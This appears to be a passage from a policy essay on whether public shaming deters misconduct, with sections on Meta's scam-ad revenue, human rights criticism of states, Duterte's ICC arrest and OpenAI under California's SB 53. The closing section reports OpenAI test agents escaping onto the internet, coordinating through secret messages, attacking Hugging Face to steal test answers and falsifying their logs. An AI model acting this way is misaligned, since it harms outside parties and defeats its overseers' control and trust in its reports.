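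The documents support part of this defence. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. It wanted less scam advertising, but it wanted the revenue to fall slowly. According to a document from November 2024, the leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

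### When paying is cheaper than stopping

Meta's figures fit fairly easily into the first section's model, in which an actor breaks the rule if b > p(s + L − g).

| Term | Meta's internal figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| b, benefit of running the riskiest ads | About $7 billion a year in revenue | The profit on that revenue |
| p, chance of exposure and a fine | Treated as certain, so 1 | The chance of losing in court as well |
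| L, penalties | Fines of up to $1 billion | The period covered, and any loss of users or advertisers |
| s, embarrassment | None | Any estimate |
| g, gain from defiance | None | Any estimate, though it is probably close to zero |

On these figures, paying is much cheaper than stopping. A fine of $1 billion equals less than two months of revenue from the riskiest ads. If Meta paid that much every year, stopping would make financial sense only if less than a seventh of the revenue was a net gain. Fines would have to exceed $7 billion a year to deter a company that kept all the revenue and was certain to be fined, or $14 billion if the chance were one in two. (California's SB 53, with fines of at most $1 million per violation, leaves a large AI developer with a similar calculation.)

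The missing numbers could change the result in either direction. A crackdown may keep honest advertisers who would otherwise leave a platform full of fraud, and Stone said that neither they nor users want scam ads. It could also cost Meta revenue from legitimate ads that it blocked by mistake.

Meta's staff separately estimated that verifying the identity of every advertiser, which Google had been phasing in since 2020, would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of total revenue in lost sales. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is as much as $9.9 billion in the first year. Another internal analysis estimated that European and British rules that would make Meta liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. The period that estimate covers is unclear, but liability on this scale might have made verification worthwhile.

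### Taiwan's fine for each ad

Taiwan threatened fines large enough to make Meta comply. A law passed in 2023 required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later the government was still dissatisfied. In 2024 regulators demanded that platforms verify all advertisers, and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

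Taiwan then had to collect little in fines. It fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. Its digital ministry reported that investment scam ads had fallen by 96 per cent and ads impersonating people by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests in markets with verification rules, scam ads immediately fell by at most 29 per cent. The ministry's figures cover particular types of scam over a longer period, and Taiwan had also begun to scan ads with its own AI system and opened a fraud-reporting portal. Verification alone probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

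Some of the harm also moved to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta's system could not show an unverified ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. Staff recognised that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless Meta applied it worldwide. They considered doing so voluntarily and planned to announce it in early 2025, but the leadership postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

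### A company that minded being shamed

Meta did pay attention to its reputation. After a fraud conference in London in March 2025, a project manager noted with satisfaction that Meta "was rarely called out", whereas at earlier events "we were explicitly and repeatedly shamed". In its internal ranking of reputational, legal and financial risks for 2025, Meta gave scams the highest possible score.

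Meta found cheaper ways to reduce criticism than verifying every advertiser. In Japan, regulators judged the company's progress by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, for obvious scams. Meta's staff worked out which searches people used most, repeated them and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, Japan did not require verification, and Meta adopted the method in other countries.

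Stone replied that removing scam ads from the library also removes them from the platform. That is true, so the searches did some good. But an official who used the same searches to estimate how common scams were would have arrived at too low a figure. In the model's terms, Meta reduced p without giving up much of b.

The documents also suggest that Meta gave more weight to complaints from advertisers and public figures than to those from ordinary users. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. By 2023 ordinary users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of those reports.

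One Meta employee tried to shame scammers with a weekly internal report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser that had drawn the most complaints. Colleagues liked the idea, but when Reuters checked five accounts from one report more than six months later, two were still active. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

Meta isn't shameless in the sense used here, because it disputes the figures, says it fights scams and tries to look as though it is succeeding. Judging by the documents, it mostly treated penalties as a cost. Taiwan is an example of how such a company responds when that cost becomes high enough.

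### Since the documents came out

After Reuters' reporting, two US senators quickly called on federal regulators to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited the reporting in a lawsuit in December 2025. Meta also changed its position on verification. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

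The announcement came four months after the first story, and Meta had cancelled a similar plan the year before, so publicity may well have contributed. But Meta also had an internal "playbook" for delaying regulation, which Reuters described on 31 December in another of the stories reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. The playbook's advice was to tell regulators about a voluntary verification scheme a year before any expected law, then ask for time to let the scheme work. The March pledge could be a response to criticism, a way of heading off regulation, or both, and users will benefit in any case if Meta meets the target.

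Private US lawsuits against Meta over scam ads have had little success. In June 2026, a federal judge threw out a case over fraudulent property ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Another judge dismissed two proposed class actions over pump-and-dump schemes that had cost investors nearly $30 million (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). Meta has also invoked Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what others post, against a suit over fake investment ads that used the faces of real financial advisers (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

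Critics mainly object that Meta knowingly kept advertisers it suspected of fraud. Meta is right that no platform could catch every scam, but that doesn't answer this objection.

Public authorities may do better. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, five months after a similar suit by Santa Clara County in California. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the complaint draws on the documents Reuters revealed. The state wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. The last demand would be an especially useful deterrent, because a company that must return its profit has no benefit left and any further penalty is a loss.

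Meta's staff may also have underestimated how large a penalty an American court can impose. In October a judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy, according to Law360's *BREAKING: Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case was not about scam ads, but the sum is 25 times the largest penalty Meta had anticipated for them.

In Germany, the operator and the founder of the financial website Finanzfluss sued Meta because scammers had used their logo and image in investment ads. They had reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the material. A Frankfurt court ruled against Meta on 16 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026) reports that the court rejected Meta's defence that it had not known about the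 content, because Meta controls what people see through its algorithms and advertising practices.

The court ordered Meta to remove the ads, pay damages and disclose how much it had earned from them, which would supply one of the numbers missing from the model. *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each repeated fake ad could cost Meta up to €250,000. That maximum is higher than Taiwan's penalty per ad, but the order protects only the people who sued. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its next steps, and it could still appeal.

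The EU could impose the largest fine. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads seen billions of times in the EU, and a risk that remained largely unchanged over four annual risk assessments. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. It opened its investigation in April 2024, so Reuters' stories did not prompt it, though the Commission says it also used public evidence from outside sources.

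Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue. That revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, well above a year's revenue from the riskiest ads. But PPC Land notes that the Commission's earlier fines under the Act, €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu, were far below the limit. A fine of that size would cost Meta less than its staff had expected.

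### Whether a bad reputation leaves less to lose

The calculation so far leaves out a scandal's effect on a company's reputation. Rhee and Haunschild's finding on market penalties suggested that a firm with a poor reputation has less to lose. In *Shame on Who?*, Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020) studied how corporate irresponsibility affects reputation and found a more complicated pattern.

Firms seen as the most socially responsible lost standing when a court confirmed that they were to blame, whereas firms with the worst records were more likely to lose standing over accusations that no court had upheld. Most reputations stayed fairly stable whatever the firm had done, and the researchers conclude that social penalties for misconduct are weaker than scholars had assumed.

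The researchers explain the loss to well-regarded firms as a reaction to hypocrisy. People may also give such firms the benefit of the doubt until a court rules against them, while they readily believe an accusation against a firm they already distrust. It is harder to explain why a court's finding did not hurt the distrusted firms in the same way. Perhaps nobody was surprised by then. These explanations are guesses about what observers were thinking. The study also measured only changes in reputation, which need not affect a firm's sales or conduct.

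A poor reputation therefore doesn't make a company immune to exposure. Watchdogs and journalists usually publish accusations rather than verdicts, and accusations may hurt a distrusted company more than an admired one. If Meta is distrusted, the leaked documents may already have done most of the damage to its reputation, and losing in Frankfurt or Brussels would add little. An order to hand over the profits would cost Meta the same amount whatever its reputation.

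## States under human rights criticism

Few courts can make a government stop torturing its prisoners in the way that a court can order Meta to hand over its profits, so human rights organisations have relied on naming and shaming for decades. Political scientists have studied the results far more closely than anyone has studied AI companies. Their findings conflict, partly because it is hard to separate the effects of criticism from what would have happened anyway.

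### Abuses after criticism

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) was the first global statistical study of human rights criticism, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Its sources of criticism were Amnesty International's press releases and reports, articles on human rights in Newsweek and The Economist, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Hafner-Burton compared this criticism with two measures of states' conduct, usually in the following year. The measures were a 0-to-8 score for political terror (murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and a 0-to-6 score for abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections.

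Governments seldom used less terror after being criticised, and torture and disappearances tended to increase. Political rights tended to improve, but in the main analysis the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Democracies responded no better than other states.

The increases in terror were also small. Hafner-Burton estimates that the country Amnesty criticised most would score about 0.1 points higher on the terror scale a year later than a similar country Amnesty had ignored. The study is better evidence that criticism failed to stop terror than that it made terror much worse.

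Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons the measures moved in different directions. A government can pass an election law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some rulers may also hold the elections their critics demand and then use violence to avoid losing them. In Zimbabwe's 2008 election, President Robert Mugabe's men persecuted the opposition until its candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew. An observer who checked only whether the country held an election would have missed the persecution.

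Other researchers found that criticism helped. *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries and found less repression after human rights criticism. *International Organizations and Government Killing* (DeMeritt 2012) found that criticism from human rights groups and the UN made governments less likely to murder civilians and reduced the severity of the killing. The criticism worked better before the killing started than afterwards.

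Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse! Does Naming and Shaming Perpetrators Reduce the Severity of Genocides*, looked only at mass killing already under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism by Amnesty, the media or the UN Commission reduced its severity. In a related study, which Peace Science Digest summarises, a single Amnesty report raised from 63 to 66.5 per cent the chance that a politicide, a mass killing of political opponents, would become less severe. That increase matters when lives are at stake, but most of the decline would have happened without the report.

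The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviews 23 reports and finds mixed results, with little evidence on which factors make shaming effective. Only two of the reports deal with mass atrocities themselves, while the others cover related outcomes such as human rights violations and the return of civil wars.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Governments that commit abuses attract criticism, so comparing criticised governments with the rest is misleading. Comparing the employers OSHA publicised with all the others has the same problem. Also, if campaigners speak up when a government is becoming more violent, later violence can look like backlash even if their criticism had no effect.

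Bias can also make criticism look more effective than it is. Criticism may be loudest at the height of a massacre, and the killing may then decline because the victims have fled or the perpetrators have achieved their aims. This is a particular worry for studies like Krain's, which start with killing already under way.

The worst abusers do not always attract the most criticism, either. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. The United States and the United Kingdom were also in the top ten, despite much lower scores. Hafner-Burton cites research showing that Amnesty reports more on powerful countries, and a powerful country may also find criticism easier to ignore.

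Statisticians try to address this by looking for something that affects how much criticism a country attracts but has no other connection with its abuses. For terror, Hafner-Burton used the number of military personnel and the share of UN votes a country missed. These measures predicted criticism only weakly, and Hafner-Burton advises particular caution about the results. A large army might also make repression easier, in which case its size would affect abuses directly.

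*Human Rights “Naming & Shaming” and Civil War Violence* (2012) found that UN criticism seemed to reduce violence, but the direction of the relationships it studied changed with the statistical technique, and it concludes that none of its results is robust. It calls for data on shorter periods and particular targets, since a yearly total can't show whether the criticism or the violence came first.

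### Group anger and the choice of critic

Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, attributes the failure of shaming to group loyalty. People draw some of their self-esteem from the standing of their nation or religion, so they may hear criticism of its practices as contempt for themselves. This is especially likely when the critics are foreigners and the practice is popular. Leaders can then organise the resulting anger through existing religious and political networks. If the resistance grows into a lasting movement, human rights may end up less protected than before.

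In the 1920s and 1930s, British churches in Kenya tried to shame their parishioners into giving up female genital cutting. Jomo Kenyatta, the independence leader, cited the campaign as an example of British cultural imperialism. By the end of the century, the rate of cutting was still around 60 per cent in an area where the clergy had shamed and excommunicated people, but 35 per cent in one where they had relied on discussion. Many other things could have caused that difference over 70 years. Shaming can also succeed under Snyder's theory, as when Chinese nationalists shamed their compatriots over foot-binding. They were insiders who argued that the practice disgraced China in the eyes of the world.

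Much of Snyder's evidence comes from psychology experiments on individuals and small groups, but governments may feign anger. Snyder acknowledges that China's indignant replies to its critics could reflect real emotion or a calculated publicity strategy.

Shaming may also have become less effective for the simpler reason that criticised governments now face smaller penalties. Snyder quotes Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, who says that one purpose of shaming was to persuade Western governments to put pressure on abusive ones, and that this now works less well. This explanation doesn't require the criticised governments to have become angrier or more shameless.

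The political scientist Rochelle Terman puts more weight on who does the criticising. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. The government under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. For more than 40,000 recommendations, they examined whether the government making the recommendation and the one receiving it had similar foreign policies or were linked by a military alliance, arms trade or aid.

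Terman and Voeten studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other's human rights records. Governments criticised their partners less harshly, but a government was more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a substantially identical one from a government with weaker ties. A government can dismiss a rival's criticism as propaganda, whereas ignoring a partner's might damage a relationship it needs. Friendly governments may also be better at guessing what their partners will agree to. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and Terman and Voeten don't claim to show that conduct improved.

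In an interview with Lee (2023), in *Q&A*, Terman concludes that shaming is most common where it is least likely to help. Governments risk little by condemning a rival, which is often popular at home, but condemning an ally can endanger trade or security. This is why the United States was reluctant to criticise Saudi Arabia over the 2018 death of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

Snyder and Terman agree that hostile outsiders make poor critics, but they draw different lessons. Snyder wants critics to be respectful, to condemn the act rather than the nation, and to compare a country with its own past instead of its neighbours. Terman wants governments with influence over an abuser to risk some of that influence. Tact should help if wounded pride is the main obstacle, but would do little to move a ruler who isn't offended and has nothing to lose.

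### Criticism in survey experiments

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who hears the criticism, which removes the selection problem. Tingley and Tomz used this method to study the Paris Agreement on climate change in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022). The agreement has no legal or economic sanctions for countries that miss their targets. They asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined it and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Participants read one of three accounts of what the government did next. Half also read that many countries had said the US should be ashamed.

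| What the US government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval most when the government had kept only part of its promise. Without criticism, a government that made the full promised cut had approval nine points higher than one that made a fifth of it. When the smaller cut was criticized, the gap grew to about 30 points. Criticism hardly reduced support for a government that did nothing, because most people already disapproved of it. Such a government may seem immune to shaming when it has already lost most of the support it could lose.

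Tingley and Tomz also tested how the government could respond to criticism. When it admitted its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more, the drop in approval for the 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to eight. When it told other countries to stop meddling, the drop shrank only to 16 points. Defiance reduced the effect of the criticism among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats, while contrition helped with all three groups.

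This is evidence against the idea that defiance usually helps. But contrition worked without further emissions cuts, which should worry anyone who hopes embarrassment will improve conduct. Tingley and Tomz point out that the public might not accept repeated apologies.

In a further climate experiment, approval fell by 13 to 19 points, with little difference between criticism from allies, other countries or both. That doesn't refute Terman, who studies how governments respond to criticism, mainly on human rights. Terman's research found that foreign shaming increased nationalist feeling and hostility to human rights advocates. People may find it easier to accept that their country has missed an emissions target than that it abuses people. The climate experiments also used an imaginary scenario, and voters who don't follow the news may never hear what foreign governments think.

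Criticism can also influence people in countries that are neither the critic nor the target. In *Champions and Pariahs*, Bassan-Nygate tested this by asking Americans about one foreign country's criticism of another's human rights record. The criticism damaged the target's reputation and improved the critic's, though the effects depended on US relations with each country. The criticism also slightly strengthened support for the norm, which fits Allison's argument that shaming can influence an audience when the target is unmoved.

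A worse reputation among Americans does not necessarily change how the target behaves. It becomes a penalty only if the US government or American consumers respond, for example by reducing aid or buying less. But the critic's own image improves immediately, which may help explain why governments keep shaming rivals who ignore them.

### Why a norm-breaker can seem authentic

*The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) tries to explain why some voters reward, rather than punish, a politician who lies and openly breaks accepted rules. It distinguishes a lie about something only the speaker knows, such as a secret affair, from one that everybody can recognise as false. A politician who tells the first kind hopes to get away with it and still claims to value honesty. Telling an obvious lie openly challenges the rule that politicians should tell the truth.

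Some voters may welcome that challenge if they believe that the people in charge claim to represent everyone but really serve themselves or a favoured group. A polite opponent of the establishment might join it after the election, but joining is much harder for a candidate who has publicly broken its rules and been condemned by it. Voters can therefore take the condemnation as proof that the candidate is on their side.

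Hahl and colleagues tested this in two online experiments about an imaginary student election whose main issue was a ban on alcohol. They led participants to identify with one of two groups, each with its own candidate. In some versions, the candidate opposing the ban truthfully criticised the research behind it. In others, the candidate lied about the research and made a misogynistic remark. Participants in the rival group never found this candidate authentic. Those in the candidate's own group found the liar authentic only when the experiment had also given them reason to think the political system was failing them.

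The experiments suggest that distrust of the establishment partly explains the reaction, since party loyalty alone would have produced the same reaction whether or not the system seemed fair. In a survey the researchers ran after the 2016 US election, most of Donald Trump's supporters recognised one of his best-known false claims as untrue, yet saw him as highly authentic. However, an imaginary vote about alcohol differs greatly from a national election, and a voter can find someone authentic without supporting everything they do.

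This is the clearest account of how an actor could gain from defiance. In the earlier model, that gain, g, is usually zero or small. For a politician whose supporters distrust the critics, g may grow with each new condemnation, and it would be largest when the most respected institutions join in. Musk similarly invited his supporters to see criticism as an attack by the establishment when he accused Britain of wanting censorship. But a leader who depends on people who trust those institutions does not gain in this way.

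Keen argues in *When does shaming backfire?* that some leaders provoke condemnation on purpose, then unite their followers against their critics. Keen also doubts that such leaders are entirely without shame, and thinks Trump finds losing, apologising and looking weak deeply shameful. This is opinion rather than data, but it suggests that critics may do better to ask what would embarrass a particular leader than to assume that leader shares their own sense of shame.

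### Duterte's war on drugs

Snyder names Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, as an example of shameless populist politics. Duterte had been mayor of Davao and ran for president as an outsider who would kill criminals. In September 2016, three months after taking office, he compared himself to Hitler and said he would be happy to slaughter the country's three million drug addicts. That December he said that as mayor he had personally killed suspected criminals. By the government's count, police killed more than 6,000 people in drug operations during his presidency. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court estimated that between 12,000 and 30,000 civilians had died by March 2019.

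Foreign criticism began almost at once. In August 2016 two UN human rights experts called on the government to stop the killings, and Duterte threatened to leave the UN. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Council voted 18 to 14 to ask for a report on the situation, and his government rejected the resolution as one-sided.

Duterte remained popular at home. In December 2016 the Philippine pollster Social Weather Stations found that 85 per cent of adults were satisfied with the drug campaign. In the same survey, 94 per cent thought it important to capture suspects alive, and 78 per cent worried that they or someone they knew would be killed extrajudicially. Many people evidently liked the campaign but not the killing, and some may have been afraid to tell an interviewer they disapproved. Duterte had also been popular since the start of his term, so defying the UN can't have been the main reason for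 his popularity.

A killing that outraged Filipinos had a more visible effect. In August 2017 police shot Kian delos Santos, a 17-year-old student, and claimed that he had fired at them. Security camera footage and witnesses contradicted their account. Duterte's net satisfaction rating fell from 66 to 48 within a few months, and in October he took the police off the drug campaign, but he brought them back in December. A court later convicted three officers of the murder.

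This fits Snyder's view that criticism works better when it comes from inside the country and concerns a particular act. It also shows that Duterte would make some concessions when his own public objected, though not for long.

Duterte boasted about killing, though his spokesmen sometimes explained his remarks away as jokes or exaggeration. He came close to being a shameless actor, but the police under him behaved like people with something to hide, routinely reporting that suspects had fought back.

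Duterte could not dismiss the ICC as easily. Its prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of the killings in February 2018, and five weeks later he announced that the Philippines would leave the court. He would have had less reason to leave if he had been sure the court could never act against him. The withdrawal took effect in March 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In September 2021 its judges authorised a full investigation.

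### The arrest and the break with the Marcos family

For several years the investigation seemed unlikely to lead to an arrest. The ICC has no police force, so like the European regulators that fined Clearview, it needed others to enforce its decisions. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who succeeded Duterte in 2022, had won the election in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice-president. In January 2024 Marcos said his government would give the ICC no help.

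The alliance then ended. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in June 2024, and that November she said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were murdered. The House of Representatives, where Marcos's allies had a majority, held hearings on the drug war and impeached her in February 2025. On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested her father at Manila airport on an ICC warrant, and he was on a plane to The Hague that night.

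The government said it was acting on a request that came through Interpol, the international police organisation. But while the families were allies, Marcos had promised not to cooperate, and the arrest came five weeks after the impeachment. The break between the families best explains the timing, and without it Duterte might well have remained free in Davao.

The feud alone does not explain Duterte's arrest. Marcos needed a warrant to send his rival to The Hague, and the ICC needed evidence to issue one. Relatives of the dead, journalists, priests and human rights groups had spent years collecting testimony while their publicity appeared to achieve nothing. Their work gave the court a case, which the government then had a motive to help because of the feud. A ruler who stays on good terms with his successor could probably avoid arrest despite equally good evidence, so the threat of arrest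 is an unreliable deterrent to future rulers.

The arrest did not turn the public against the Dutertes. Pulse Asia, another Philippine pollster, found that approval of Marcos fell from 42 to 25 per cent between February and March 2025, while approval of Sara Duterte rose from 52 to 59 per cent. Food prices and other grievances may account for part of Marcos's fall. In May, voters in Davao elected the elder Duterte mayor by a landslide while he was detained in the Netherlands. He still had the political support he had gained through defiance, but it could not get him released.

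Prosecutors have charged Duterte with crimes against humanity over at least 76 killings, some from his time as mayor. A hearing on whether the evidence justified a trial was planned for September 2025 but was delayed after his lawyers argued that he was too ill to take part. The judges found him fit enough in January 2026 and held the hearing the following month.

Duterte's frankness may have helped prosecutors, who have to show that the killings followed a policy. This is usually difficult because officials deny having one. When the judges authorised the investigation in 2021, they cited his public statements encouraging the killings. In October 2024 he told a Senate inquiry that he offered "no apologies, no excuses" for the drug war and took full responsibility for it. A prosecutor could use that statement as evidence, even if his supporters saw it as courageous.

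## Promises backed by law: OpenAI and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets each AI company write its own safety framework but requires the company to follow what it publishes. California can enforce the law against AI companies based there without another government's help, whereas the International Criminal Court could try Duterte only because another government chose to hand him over.

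### What the law requires

The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

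The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company may change its framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

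Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will give legislators and the governor an annual summary that names no companies, so these reports are meant to inform officials rather than embarrass anyone.

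The whistleblower rules protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it may not use a contract to stop them. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors lost their protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

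Late changes to the bill also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If half of that was OpenAI's, the company took in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, or every 21 minutes if its share was a quarter. For a company just large enough to fall under the main duties, $1 million is about 17 and a half hours of revenue.

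An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed much larger penalties. They could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the first penalty could have been as high as $100 million.

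### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog that publicised xAI's missed deadline, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. An early accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog thought OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

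In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework required by SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasing danger for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In tier 2 for loss of control, for example, a model can do the sustained, complex work of a human expert and reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

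OpenAI released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the safety documents for these models mention no tiers in any category. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations this year on that basis.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, rating Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. It also said this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

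This explains why OpenAI used the older policy, but the law binds the company to the document it designated. OpenAI has a better defence in the framework's wording, which promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". SB 53 also requires companies to publish summaries of their assessments, but not tier numbers. And readers learn much the same from Astra's "critical" rating as they would from a tier 3 rating for cyber offence.

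The apparent lack of a summary on loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. The Midas Project says OpenAI doesn't assess this risk under the Preparedness Framework, but according to the newer framework, OpenAI currently estimates it. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of the results for these three models, unless it didn't make the estimates, in which case it apparently failed to follow its own framework. A court might accept other passages in the safety documents as an adequate summary, but no court has considered the question, and the Midas Project has no right to bring a case.

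The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations, which the law doesn't specify. For three models, each missing three tiers, the maximum would be $3 million if the court counts by model and $9 million if it counts by tier. Even $3 million might get OpenAI to publish ratings it already has, since publishing them costs almost nothing. The fine would matter far less if an honest rating meant delaying a major model. In the framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until it has added sufficient safeguards, and a delay could cost it much more than $9 million.

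### The Hugging Face attack

California has since sued OpenAI, but not over the missing tiers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

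According to state officials, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts deception in tests designed to elicit deception. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, but OpenAI was testing their hacking skills rather than trying to elicit deception, so the exemption may not apply. California would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI, an AI law research institute, thinks it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under California's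 law or similar ones in New York and Illinois.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, and suggested shutdown controls and independent audits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack may have changed OpenAI's mind, or the company may have wanted to look responsible and have its competitors face the same costs. Either way, a company that didn't care about being caught would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules afterward.

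The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that month. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, after assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The state says it has received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over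 AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

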